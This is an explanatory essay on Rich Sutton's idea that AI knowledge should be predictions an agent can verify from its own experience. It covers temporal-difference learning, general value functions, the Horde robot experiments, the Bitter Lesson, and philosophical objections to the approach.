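# Rich Sutton's case for grounding AI knowledge in an agent's own experience

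## Why Sutton wants AI systems to check their own knowledge

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies how a system can learn from the consequences of its actions. For about 25 years he has argued that an AI system should hold its knowledge as predictions of what it will sense if it acts in a particular way. The system can test such a prediction by acting and observing what follows, so it could find and correct its own mistakes without human help. The argument recently reached a wider audience through *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Sutton. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning in this way.

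### The notes of November 2001

Sutton set out the problem in three short notes written within four days. In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, Sutton (2001) began by asking whether people or the machine itself keeps a machine's knowledge correct, since a machine that knows a great deal will inevitably have some of it wrong.

When Sutton was writing, AI systems usually relied on people to check their knowledge. The best-known example was CYC, Doug Lenat's project to codify a vast body of knowledge in a database. Such a database may contain the statement that birds have wings, but it cannot find out whether they do. If someone enters a false statement, or if two harmless-looking statements interact badly, a person has to find and fix the problem. "Never program anything bigger than your head," Sutton (2001) wrote in *Verification, The Key to AI*. He concluded that such systems can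 never become really large, because their size is limited by what the people maintaining them can monitor and understand.

From this he drew what he called the verification principle, that an AI system "can create and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it ..." the knowledge on its own. People can maintain knowledge for a system, and may do it well if the system is small. The principle matters because of a further premise, that a large system holds far more knowledge than people have the attention to maintain. That premise is empirical, and Sutton's evidence for it came largely from chess.

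Many early chess programmers wrote rules for which kind of move to make in which kind of position. There were too many kinds of position, and every new rule interacted with the old ones in ways nobody had foreseen. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not use such rules. It searched through the continuations of each possible move and scored the move by the positions it led to, so it could check for itself which move was better. But it could not search to the end of the game, so it relied on a formula for scoring positions, which people had tuned and the machine never assessed. The search could therefore verify only that a move led to a position with a high score. If the formula was wrong about that position, nothing in the machine would detect the error. The backgammon program TD-Gammon also assessed and improved its own scoring function.

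Programmers of chess and backgammon systems avoid one large difficulty because the consequences of a legal move are known in advance. The outcomes of everyday actions are less certain. For example, if Sutton carries a bagel to a colleague's office, the colleague may not be there. Planning systems of the time relied on people to enter the outcomes of actions accurately by hand, though such outcomes might make up most of a system's knowledge.

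In a note from the day before he stated the principle, Sutton (2001) sympathetically explained that the field put up with unverified knowledge because it is easy to write down. "There is a book on the table" takes seven words, but even a small part of a test for it would have to mention what an agent would see and feel when picking the book up. "I can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor" leaves out the routines for finding the stairs, opening doors and coping with a closed stairway.

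Connecting words to sensors is not enough to let a robot check its own knowledge. A robot may have a visual routine that recognises doorways, which makes its knowledge of doorways grounded, or tied to sensation and action. But if it fails to get through one and the program doesn't count that failure against the routine, the robot will keep making the same mistake until a person corrects it. Sutton's remedy was to attach a test of success to the behaviour. In his example, a chair detector depends on people to say which things are chairs, but a robot that can try to sit, and can measure whether it succeeded, can train its own detector of things it can sit on.

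Testing whether something is a chair by whether one can sit on it changes the concept, because a low wall would count as a chair but a doll's-house chair would not. Sutton accepted this and allowed that the system's representations might differ from everyone else's. He did not offer a comparable test for birds' wings, and it is harder to think of one.

### Driving to work: the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

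Sutton had already proposed in March 2000 a kind of knowledge that an AI system can check for itself, namely predictions about what will happen if one behaves in a certain way. One of his examples was how long it takes to drive to work.

A program that drives a car to the same office every morning is an example of an *agent*. It receives sensations, such as camera images, the time and the car's speed, and it acts by steering and braking. Its *experience* is the stream of these sensations and actions in ordinary operation. A set of traffic photographs that people have collected and labelled is not experience in this sense. At each step the agent also receives a number called the *reward*, which defines its goal. If the reward is minus one for every minute on the road, the agent does best by arriving as soon as possible. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each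 state. One policy is to always take the bridge. The *value function* of a policy gives the total future reward to expect from each state if the agent follows that policy. In this example, the value of sitting in the driveway is minus the expected length of the drive in minutes.

The agent could improve its estimate by waiting until it arrives and comparing. *Temporal-difference learning*, the method most closely associated with Sutton, does not wait. Suppose the agent predicts 30 minutes from the driveway. Ten minutes later it reaches the bridge, meets a queue, and predicts 26 minutes more. The total now looks like 36, so the first prediction was apparently six minutes short, and the agent can correct it at once. In symbols:

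V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

V(s) is the estimated value of the earlier state, V(s′) is that of the later one, and r is the reward received in between. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant reward count for less, and the step size α sets how much of the error to correct. If γ is 1 and α is ½, the driveway's value moves from −30 to −30 + ½(−10 − 26 + 30) = −33, so the agent's new estimate is 33 minutes.

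The agent checked its earlier prediction using a clock and its own later prediction, without being given the right answer. The later prediction may also be wrong, but the chain of predictions ends at the arrival, when the agent observes the actual time. TD-Gammon (TD stands for "temporal difference") used this method to learn its scoring function, a value function for backgammon.

Sutton extended this idea from driving times to conditional predictions in general. In his account, such a prediction depends on the state in which the agent makes it, the policy the agent would follow, and the outcome it is waiting for. To check the prediction, the agent follows the policy from that state until the outcome occurs, then compares what happened with what it predicted. Sutton proposed that much, if not most, of our knowledge takes this form.

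One of his examples makes the proposal seem less extravagant. If you know at noon that a bus will come to the corner within the hour, you can easily express this as a prediction tied to an outcome: when the bus arrives, it will be one o'clock or earlier. This prediction implies that if no bus has come by 12:55, one is certain to arrive in the next five minutes. A list of separate one-in-six chances for each ten-minute slot does not capture that. Later work on general value functions, and the robot system Horde, turned this idea into working algorithms.

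### Predictive, empirical and abstract

By the spring of 2007, the idea had become a laboratory project called PEAK, short for "predictive empirical abstract knowledge". Sutton (2007) announced its start in *iCORE Annual Report 2007*, a report on a research grant. In 2009 he used the phrase as the title of a workshop paper, which called such knowledge a grand challenge. The difficulty is in making knowledge predictive, empirical and abstract at the same time, so it helps to consider each property separately.

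Knowledge is *predictive* if it concerns what will happen if an agent behaves in a certain way, so events can prove it right or wrong. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019), which cites the 2009 paper, describes agents that make many predictions about their own behaviour and relate them to one another to express more conceptual knowledge.

Knowledge is *empirical* if its terms are the agent's own sensations and actions. Sutton described this as "a form directly in terms of experience" in a 2019 talk presented in insideHPC's *Toward a General AI-Agent Architecture*. This is a strict requirement, because a statement like "The car is ten metres ahead" refers to cars and metres, and neither is a sensor reading. An agent would have to restate it, perhaps as the number of seconds at its present speed before its bumper registers a collision. In an April 2001 note, Sutton concluded that all knowledge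 is fundamentally private, since one agent's sensations have no necessary relation to another's. He did not deny that the physical world exists, but regarded it as the best hypothesis for explaining the data of experience.

Making knowledge abstract is in tension with keeping it predictive and empirical. A forecast of the next camera pixel is both predictive and empirical, but it is nearly useless for deciding where to have lunch. CYC was full of abstract knowledge but had no way to test it. The challenge was to represent concepts such as lunchrooms and chairs while keeping them tied to sensor data. *Making Meaning* (2019) notes that general concepts are difficult to express as predictions, a problem researchers sometimes call the "abstraction gap".

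Sutton's purpose had not changed since 2001. Sutton (2010) wrote in the *iCORE Annual Report 2010* that the key question was how to organise knowledge so that a machine can verify, learn and use it "without continual tending by human experts". The 2007 report had used the same wording for the question.

### Four steps towards experience

In a February 2022 talk, Sutton placed this program in the history of AI. The abstract, in the *AI Seminar* (2022) of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), describes four steps in AI's move towards experience, two mostly past and two in progress or still to come. In each step, he says, researchers begin without using experience because that approach is more intuitive, but it eventually limits how far their systems can grow.

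The first step was *agenthood*. Most early AI systems had no sensations and took no actions. A typical program was given a starting arrangement of toy blocks and a desired one, and worked out the moves to get from one to the other. Sutton remarks in *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI* that no one ever carried out the solution. By 1995, the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, had made the intelligent agent its unifying theme.

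*Reward* came next, with the agent's goal defined as a signal in its experience. Sutton calls this formulation "widely used but rarely loved". Many researchers would rather state goals as conditions of the world, such as reaching a destination or benefiting humanity. They settle for reward because the agent receives it directly and no one has to interpret it.

The third step concerns *state*, the agent's representation of its present situation. The classical approach describes the outside world with facts such as "the grass is wet" or "block C is on block A". Sutton instead proposes a summary of past experience that helps the agent predict and control future experience. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, used the last four frames on the screen, a crude summary that its designers chose. Other methods learn the summary themselves.

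The last step, and potentially the biggest, is *predictive knowledge*. In his slides, Sutton acknowledges "quite a gap" between statements like "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "most birds have wings" and statements like "my foot is sore" and "the 7th pixel will be blue in 3 steps". He argues that it must still be possible to bridge this gap, because agents gain information about the world only through their sensors and affect it only through their actions. They therefore know the world only through experience, and everything they know about it is a fact about their experience.

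The final inference does not follow. All our evidence about the Eiffel Tower comes through the senses, but that does not make the Eiffel Tower a fact about the senses. Philosophers have debated this before, and Sutton's note of April 2001 ends with a reminder to himself to relate his view to logical positivism, the school that tied the meaning of a statement to the experiences that would verify it. His engineering proposal may need only the weaker claim that each thing an agent knows has consequences in experience that the agent can test.

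The history is also only modest evidence for the next two steps Sutton proposes. Agenthood and reward did become standard, but that is a trend of two steps, and Sutton, who recounts it, worked to bring it about. He rejects the suggestion that people could build in the important abstractions now and connect them to experience later. He says this has never succeeded at scale and cites his essay "The Bitter Lesson."

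### The Bitter Lesson

That essay has become far better known than anything else in the program, but it came too late to be the foundation. The verification principle was more than seventeen years old when the essay appeared in March 2019. *Explaining Richard Sutton's AI Research Slogans* reproduces a list Sutton revised in 2006 that includes "Don't ask the agent to know what it can't verify".

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers should expect the price of computing to keep falling exponentially. Over the few years of a research project, the price looks roughly constant, so the obvious way to do better is to build in what people know about the problem. But over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake methods that cannot. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

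Sutton offers four case histories as evidence. In chess, deep search beat programs that drew on human understanding of the game. Search also prevailed in Go some twenty years later, with the help of learning by self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a 1970s competition against systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Each time, building in human knowledge helped at first and pleased the researchers, but the gains levelled off and the built-in knowledge even hindered further progress. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to write in by hand, and that designers should build in only the methods that let an agent discover those contents for itself.

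Four successes chosen in hindsight cannot establish a law, and the vision case supports Sutton's argument less clearly than the others. He lists space and symmetries among the things not to build in, yet he grants that the winning networks use convolution, which applies the same pattern detector at every position in an image and so builds in an assumption about space. The four cases support building in less knowledge, but they do not show that the right amount is close to none.

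The Bitter Lesson is only indirectly related to verification. It concerns which methods gain from more computation, whereas the verification principle concerns what makes knowledge maintainable. A method can benefit greatly from more computation and still rely on people to decide what is true. The 2019 essay presents Deep Blue as a success, but in 2001 Sutton used it as an example of a machine that could not check its own scoring function. The winning speech recognisers learned from huge training sets, and Sutton wrote in his 2022 slides that this kind of learning "does not involve experience". Other systems could check their own knowledge but would gain little from more computation. A commuting program with a table of twelve travel times could check every entry against the clock, but a million times more computing power would hardly improve it.

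Sutton can connect the two claims only by assuming that human labour is the bottleneck in both. If people must prepare the data and correct the errors, extra processors will eventually have nothing to work on. An agent gains experience through its ordinary operation, without extra human work, and can learn from as much of that experience as its computer can handle. The assumption is plausible, but neither the verification principle nor the case histories prove it.

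Sutton now presents the two ideas together. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he used a May 2026 lecture at MIT to ask for an agent whose design contains nothing specific to the world and which can tell for itself whether it is doing well. He left the case of large language models undecided, as they benefit from more computation but learn from human writing.

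## Knowledge as predictions: general value functions and Horde

In his March 2000 note "Mind is About Conditional Predictions", Sutton gave examples such as predicting bus times and drives to work, and made the broader proposal that such predictions are what philosophers call concepts. He added that planning methods could use them directly, since a planner needs to know where each way of behaving would lead. The note had no general formula for these predictions and no method for learning thousands of them from one stream of data, but Sutton's group at Alberta had both by 2011.

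### Four functions that pose a question

An ordinary value function answers one kind of question: how much reward will the agent receive if it follows a given policy? Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, pointed out that the same mathematics works for any other signal. They defined a *general value function* (GVF), in which whoever poses the question is free to choose four functions:

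- π, the policy, is the way of behaving that the question is about.
- r, the signal, is a number to add to the total at each state the agent reaches.
- γ, the termination function, is the probability of carrying on after reaching a state, so the chance of stopping there is 1 − γ.
- z, the final value, is a number to add once, for the state in which the prediction stops.

If the prediction stops after n steps, the total is

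G = r(S₁) + r(S₂) + … + r(Sₙ) + z(Sₙ)

and the GVF is the expected value of that total:

q(s, a; π, γ, r, z) = E[ G | S₀ = s, A₀ = a, then follow π until γ ends the prediction ]

In the driving example, γ was a discount on distant reward. It can also be read as the probability of continuing, because discounting by 0.9 at each step gives the same expected total as a 10% chance of stopping at each step. The stopping is only notional. In a race, one GVF may stop at the halfway point and another when the runner gets home, but neither interrupts the runner.

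The table shows how different choices produce different questions. The motor example comes from *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time*, by Modayil, White and colleagues, and the others come from *Horde*.

| Question | π | r | γ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many more moves will this game last? | the player's policy | 1 | 0 when the game is over, otherwise 1 | 0 |
| How many steps will the wheel take to stop? | always stop | 1 | 0 once the wheel is slow enough, otherwise 1 | 0 |
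| How hot will the motor be when the light sensor saturates, or after about two seconds? | the robot's present behaviour | 0 | 0 at saturation, otherwise 0.95 | the motor's temperature |
| How much light can I soon get? | the best policy found so far | the light reading | 0.9 | 0 |

The four functions define a question, and the agent's learned estimate is its answer. Sutton and colleagues call the answer true, "or more precisely, accurate", to the extent that its values match those of the GVF. The GVF's definition also specifies how to check the estimate by following π, counting r and z, and using γ to determine when to stop.

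However, a GVF is an average, so one trial rarely shows whether an estimate is right. If the agent predicts five steps and takes seven, five may still be the correct average. To check, the agent would have to try many times from the same state, and a robot can seldom return to exactly the same state. Sutton and colleagues accept that one can rarely measure the error exactly. The GVF's definition determines the correct value, but the agent can only estimate it from samples.

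### How many steps until I hit something?

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall and has to predict how many steps remain before it hits an obstacle. The policy is always to drive forward. Each step adds 1 to the total, so r = 1, and nothing more is added at the end, so z = 0. The termination function γ is 0 at the obstacle and 1 everywhere else.

The robot's present estimate is 5. It moves forward one step, and its estimate from the new position is 3. One step has passed and three seem to remain, so the first estimate should apparently have been 4. The error is

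1 + 3 − 5 = −1

With a step size of 0.3, the robot changes the first estimate to 5 + 0.3 × (−1) = 4.7.

At the obstacle γ is 0, so the next prediction is multiplied by 0 and the correction doesn't depend on any other prediction. If the estimate just before impact was 2, the error is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, and the estimate falls to 1.7. As the robot repeats the drive, the estimate one step from the wall settles at 1, which lets the estimate two steps away settle at 2, and so on back across the room.

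In the experiment on a real robot, a person defined "obstacle" as a front infrared sensor reading above a fixed threshold. The definition doesn't mention a wall. A surface that reflects little infrared light might never push the reading that high, so the robot could drive into it without its prediction ever being wrong.

### Learning about one policy while following another

The robot learns this prediction only from driving forward. An agent can follow only one policy at a time, so it cannot learn the results of thousands of ways of behaving by practising each in turn. It has to learn them off-policy, from whatever it happens to be doing.

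Modayil and colleagues give the example of a car that learns, while a person drives it, how long it takes to stop. If it learned only from complete runs of the policy "brake until stationary", it would have to ignore most of the driver's braking. An off-policy learner can learn every time the driver brakes, even if the car doesn't stop. Temporal-difference learning suits these incomplete runs because it needs only a single step and the next prediction.

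Off-policy learning can become unstable because of how robots represent their situation. Exactly the same sensor readings hardly ever recur, so the robot describes each state by features. On the Alberta robot, most features were overlapping intervals of sensor readings, each either on or off. Each prediction is the sum of the learned weights of the features that are on. Changing a weight to correct one prediction therefore changes the predictions for other states that share the feature, often including the next state, whose prediction was used to calculate the correction. When the agent follows the policy it is learning about, it soon visits those other states and corrects their predictions too. When it is learning about a different policy, it may not visit them, and the errors can compound until the weights grow without limit.

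Horde used the GQ(λ) algorithm to prevent this. Hamid Maei and Sutton introduced it in *GQ(lambda)* (2010), which gives the ultimate goal as "a universal prediction learning algorithm" for knowledge grounded in experience. GQ(λ) compares each prediction with what the policy in question would do next, even if the robot does something else. It also keeps a fading record of recently active features, so that one error can correct several earlier predictions. If the robot takes an action the policy would never take, the algorithm erases the earlier part of the record, because what follows is no longer evidence about that policy.

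GQ(λ) protects against runaway errors with a second set of weights, which learns to predict the error itself. When these weights predict an error, GQ(λ) also adjusts the main weights on the next state's features, to allow for a side effect that ordinary temporal-difference learning ignores. This correction disappears when no error is expected. The computation per step grows only in proportion to the number of features, so a laptop can run many copies at once.

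### The Critterbot experiments

Sutton and colleagues tested these ideas on the Critterbot, a comma-shaped robot on three wheels that could drive into walls for hours without damage. It sensed light, heat, sound, infrared, magnetic fields and the condition of its own motors. Some of these readings would be hard to model by hand. For instance, the data servers in the next room could disturb the magnetometer.

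Horde consists of many small learners, called *demons*, each of which learns one GVF. A prediction demon estimates what would happen under a given policy. A control demon's policy is to take the action its own estimate ranks highest, so it learns how to bring about an outcome.

In the first experiment, a single demon learned to predict the time to an obstacle while the robot cycled through driving forward, reversing and resting. Its only input was which of 26 intervals the front infrared reading fell into. For three of those intervals, the researchers compared its predictions with the actual number of steps to the obstacle and found them accurate.

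Another lone demon predicted how long a wheel would take to stop. The robot alternated between spinning at full speed and resting, first on carpet, then suspended in the air, then on a wooden floor. After each change, the demon adjusted its prediction to the new stopping time without being told that the surface had changed. This small example satisfies the verification principle. But each experiment used only one demon, so neither tested whether many can learn together, and in both, people had chosen the question, the sensor and the intervals.

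The third experiment did involve parallel learning. The robot turned left, turned right or stopped at random, while eight control demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading. After 100,000 steps, or just under three hours, all eight performed nearly optimally when the researchers gave them control. A demon learning alone, while the robot followed that demon's developing policy, needed about 25,000 steps. Eight such runs would take about 200,000 steps, so learning in parallel halved the data needed. Sutton and colleagues suggested that thousands or millions more demons could have learned from the same experience, making the saving enormous, but the experiment does not show this. Random turning is also unusually good practice for tasks that require only turning and stopping.

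In the last experiment, the robot chose at random among 27 combinations of wheel speeds every half-second for about 8.5 hours, wandering around a pen with a bright light on one side. A control demon then learned from two passes through the recording of 61,200 steps. When the researchers put the robot in the middle of the pen, facing away from the light, it typically turned at once and drove towards the light. The demon had learned purposeful behaviour from random movements, though it learned from a recording and not in real time.

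### Thousands of predictions, and a thousand policies

Each of these experiments had its own learning settings, features and behaviour. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, a 2012 follow-up, White, Modayil and Sutton observed that nobody could tailor these to each of thousands of predictions.

The group first tried making larger numbers of predictions with a single policy. *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (2011) describes the approach, in which a robot continually predicts what its sensors will register next, over several lengths of time. In the version Modayil and colleagues report, the robot followed the walls of its pen for three hours and 20 minutes. Ten times a second, a laptop updated 2,160 predictions about the robot's 53 sensor and software signals and several hundred of its features. The predictions extended between 0.1 and 8 seconds ahead, and all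 used the same features and settings. Every prediction became more accurate than the best constant guess. The predictions for one light sensor rose before the robot reached the lamp, and ended up about as accurate as the best the researchers could compute afterwards from the whole record.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn a great many predictions in real time. But the predictions were all about what would happen if the robot kept following walls, so ordinary temporal-difference learning was enough.

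The 2012 study tested the harder, off-policy case. White and colleagues had the robot act at random while it learned 795 predictions, covering 53 sensors, five policies and three time scales. Each policy repeated a single action, such as driving forward. About every five seconds, the robot switched to one of the policies for five seconds so that the researchers could compare its predictions with what happened. These tests took up half of the 7.3-hour experiment. On average, the predictions explained a substantial part of the variation in the outcomes. None of them diverged, although some had in earlier runs with larger step sizes.

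Such tests were not feasible with a thousand policies. White and colleagues generated the policies at random and had the robot learn one prediction about each, again in real time. To measure progress, they estimated an internal error, roughly the extent to which successive predictions disagreed in ways that could be corrected using the available features. That error can fall to zero while the predictions are still poor. For example, a robot whose features do not distinguish carpet from wood may learn to predict an average stopping time that is wrong on both.

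The researchers had some reason to trust the measure, because it had followed much the same course as the real errors for 265 predictions that they could also test directly. Still, the result is awkward for a research program built on verification, because the robot learned predictions for a thousand policies without carrying out any of them to check. Each update used a real sensor reading but otherwise relied on another prediction.

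In the abstract of his 2011 NeurIPS talk, *Learning About Sensorimotor Data*, Sutton expected that a larger computer, or a comparable laptop in a few years, could learn millions of meaningful predictions. Together, these predictions would form a detailed model of the world that an agent could use for planning.

### What an agent could do with the predictions

The Horde experiments did not include such planning. Sutton and colleagues acknowledged that they had made "only suggestive comments about how such knowledge could be used". They regarded this as an important limitation, but thought it reasonable to work on learning first.

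A small study by Modayil and colleagues suggests one possible use. They worked with a robotic arm on which people who have lost an arm practise controlling a prosthesis. The user has too few usable muscle signals to control four joints separately, and must switch from one joint to the next in a fixed order. After 15 minutes, the learned predictions of which joint the user would move next were usually correct. Offering the joints in the predicted order would have cut switching time by more than 14% compared with the best fixed order. That figure is projected from recorded data, since nobody had yet used the arm with the new order.

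Planting (2012), in *Unleashing the Horde*, rebuilt the system in a simulated world for a bachelor's thesis, with mixed results. One demon predicted that an agent would need 30.7 steps to finish, when the average was 39.0, and Planting could not explain the difference. In another test, a coloured spot near the agent's starting point indicated which of two corners held a reward and which a penalty. A control demon whose only input was the agent's position reached the reward in 35 of 100 trials. When Planting added a second demon's prediction of the colour to its inputs, it succeeded in all 100. This shows that one demon's prediction can be useful to another, but Planting already knew the solution and chose the second demon's question to fit it. Whether an agent could find such questions for itself is disputed.

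### Where the method stands in 2026

General value functions are now a standard idea in the field. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines them much as Horde did and describes their use as *auxiliary tasks*, extra predictions that a system learns alongside its main task to learn more from its data. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) applies this to a trading agent, which generates and refines its own auxiliary questions according to how much they help it trade, whether or not the answers are used directly.

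Other researchers want the predictions themselves. Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026), in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, predict how long a machine will run before it fails. This prediction has the same form as the obstacle question, with r = 1 for each step of operation and γ = 0 at failure. Training such a predictor usually requires records of machines that ran until they failed, which are scarce. Temporal-difference learning can also use incomplete records. On simulated data and a NASA engine benchmark, it gave better predictions than the same kind of network trained on complete outcomes, especially when there were few complete records.

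That result supports Sutton's choice of learning method more than his account of knowledge. The system learns from records people collected, takes no actions, and may rely on an expert's annotations to define failure.

Predictions made at a working water treatment plant come closer to the original idea, because they are about the plant's own sensors. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) presented them as a first step toward controlling the plant. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (August 2026) still used the plant's sensors as a prediction problem, to help choose a learning system's settings before deployment.

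The algorithms behind Horde have been less popular than GVFs themselves. *Prediction in Intelligence*, a comparison by Rafiee, Ghiassian, Sutton and colleagues, noted that many ambitious GVF projects used simpler methods without the correction for side effects. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025) found that the corrected methods had rarely been used with deep neural networks, and developed versions that suit them. They put one into PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and the modified PPO did significantly better than the original in two simulated control tasks and about as well in two others.

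The theory has also developed slowly. White and colleagues wrote in 2012 that GTD(λ), the close relative of GQ(λ) that they used, was guaranteed to converge. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that earlier proofs for such methods with a fading record covered only variants that keep the weights within bounds. It proves convergence without that restriction, but also describes the original gradient method as slow.

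An agent that learns about many policies at once also needs a way to choose its actions while it learns. Horde's robot mostly acted at random. *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation* (2025) includes a comparison with GVFExplorer, a method that favours actions whose long-term results vary most under the policies of interest, because those results take the most data to estimate.

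Sutton's plan for connecting predictions to planning is now the Oak architecture. The 2025 NeurIPS abstract *The Oak Architecture* describes an agent that constructs a new feature, sets itself a subtask based on it, and learns an option (a way of behaving with a rule for when it ends) that solves the subtask. The agent then learns to predict the results of the option and uses those predictions to plan. If this worked, people would no longer have to write the questions, and the answers would be useful for planning. Sutton does not think the necessary learning methods exist yet. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that when he founded the lab with Khurram Javed, he called today's deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas.

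## Can predictions amount to abstract knowledge?

Some of the sharpest objections to predictive knowledge come from people who work on it. In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Patrick Pilarski, one of Horde's creators, and his Alberta colleague Alex Kearney ask whether an accurate prediction counts as knowledge. In a companion paper, *Making Meaning*, Kearney and Oliver Oxton doubt that a general value function (GVF) has any meaning on its own.

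### Accurate for the wrong reasons

Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. Horde's creators treated accuracy as truth but had no separate account of justification. Kearney and Pilarski reject the idea that accuracy could also provide justification, so that a reliably accurate learner would count as justified. They use the philosopher Alvin Goldman's example of a driver who passes through countryside full of fake barn fronts, happens to look at the one real barn, and thinks "barn". The driver is right by luck, and whether the driver is reliable depends on whether we count only that barn or all the fakes around it.

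A GVF learner has the same problem. Even one that outputs random numbers will occasionally be exactly right, so a single success proves little. Nobody can test a learner in every state, and Kearney and Pilarski argue that nothing in the world determines which smaller set of states to test.

They add an example in which two learners predicted the angle of a robotic arm's elbow over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. Both had the same question, algorithm and step size, but they used different features. One learner's prediction rose and fell before the elbow angle did. The other's followed the current angle and gave no warning of any movement, but it had the smaller error throughout the trial, so it was the truer of the two by Horde's standard.

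One recording cannot show how often this happens. A researcher could also change the scoring, such as by counting only errors made just before the elbow moves, but then a person would be choosing which moments matter. A better reply is that an agent needs predictions to decide what to do, and a prediction that merely follows the present helps little with that. Kearney and Pilarski conclude that accuracy does not make a prediction useful. But this reply adds a requirement of usefulness that is not part of the verification principle.

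### The same wall twice

*Making Meaning* draws on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A walker sees smoke, which is a sensation, and connects it with fire, which Kearney and Oxton call perception. To decide whether the smoke means campers or a forest fire, the walker has to apply a general concept to this particular case, a step they call generality.

A GVF learner receives sensations and connects them with a signal and a way of behaving, so it has the first two. Kearney and Oxton argue that it lacks generality, because its estimate averages over everything that has happened in a given state. A robot may correctly predict that it will hit a wall in three steps, but it cannot tell from that prediction that this is the same wall it hit ten steps ago and a hundred steps ago.

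One could reject Peirce's theory, and Kearney and Oxton grant that other theories of signs do not require generality. But they point out that redefining "meaning" would not help a robot reason about objects, which researchers had found exceptionally hard to do with predictions. They think the problem is how predictive systems are organised, and that better learning methods would not fix it. They suggest that a model relating many predictions to one another might provide the generality that a single prediction lacks.

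### Rome, prime numbers and other people

Some statements do not seem to be about anyone's future observations, however well an agent organises its predictions. They are a problem for the predictive knowledge hypothesis, the idea that all knowledge is private and reduces to predictions about one's own sensations and actions. Mark Ring uses this term in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021), a paper he began in 2010 as a collaboration with Sutton. In one of its examples, "my keys are in my pocket" means that if I put my hand in my pocket, I will feel my keys. This is a claim about what could happen, so it can be true even if I never reach for them.

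"Caesar crossed the Rubicon" is harder to translate into predictions. No action available today would let an agent watch him do it, so the prediction has to be about evidence, such as what one would read in a Roman history. A. J. Ayer accepted this consequence in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the best-known English statement of logical positivism, but later abandoned it. A fire that destroyed every record of the crossing would change the predictions without changing the fact that Caesar crossed.

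Mathematics raises a different difficulty, because an agent can test "there is no largest prime number" by picking a number and looking for a larger prime, but no number of successes would settle the claim as a proof does. The agent could instead predict that a proof-checking program will accept the proof, which fits Sutton's remark to Sequoia Capital that in mathematics, as in board games, we already know what each move does. But that prediction is about the program rather than about primes. Kurt Gödel showed that if a set of axioms is consistent, checkable by a program, and strong enough for arithmetic, some truths about numbers cannot be proved from it, so mathematical truth cannot just be whatever a checker would accept.

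As for other minds, Ring reads "most people like the taste of ice cream" as a prediction that giving someone ice cream will probably produce a perceptible improvement in mood. But a guest who hates the ice cream and hides it perfectly would also fulfil the prediction. Such predictions are evidence about what people feel, but they are not what a sentence like "she is disappointed" means, though an engineer may be content with a machine that predicts what people do.

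These cases are strong evidence against the claim that *all* knowledge is predictive, but much weaker evidence against Sutton's claim of March 2000 that much, if not most, of it is. Ring is also cautious, calling it "not inconceivable" that predictions could one day represent mathematical and historical facts, and leaving open whether there are limits.

### From a fingertip to a floor plan

Most of Ring's paper is a thought experiment about how abstract predictions built from raw sensation can become. Ring imagines a small round robot in a world of walls, rooms and doorways. It can roll forward or back, turn 30 degrees left or right, and extend a finger with a touch sensor at the tip. It also has a camera with a narrow view, whose pixels arrive in scrambled order. Ring gives the robot twelve layers of GVFs, nicknamed *forecasts*. Each layer builds on the ones below, and every forecast is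 ultimately about the fingertip.

The bottom forecast, Touch, predicts whether the sensor will register contact if the agent extends its finger now. The next layer predicts what the value of Touch would be after one turn to the left. In GVF notation, the new forecast's final value z is the old forecast's estimate. The whole construction depends on this, because it lets one prediction be about another.

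Repeating this gives twelve forecasts, arranged around the robot like the numbers on a clock. The three o'clock forecast, for example, predicts what the two o'clock forecast will be after one turn to the right. As the robot turns away from a wall, the values shift around the clock, so it still predicts that it could touch something behind it, where the camera cannot see.

In the fourth layer the robot learns an option, an extended way of behaving, in which it turns until it faces something it can touch. A new forecast gives the probability that this will succeed, which amounts to whether anything is next to the robot. The fifth layer predicts how many steps the robot would roll forward before that forecast became high, which measures distance in the robot's own steps rather than in metres. The sixth layer gives such distances in all twelve directions.

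Walls appear in the seventh layer. The question is how long the robot could keep rolling while something stays close on one side. Ring gives the option a 10% chance of ending at each step, so even an endless wall produces a forecast of only

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

The same sum gives 2.71 for a surface that ends after three steps, so a high value distinguishes a wall from a post. Later layers define a room as a place with walls nearby in four directions, and a doorway as a place with something close on both sides and a room a short way ahead. The robot could tell a kitchen from a living room by how it can get from each to the other rooms.

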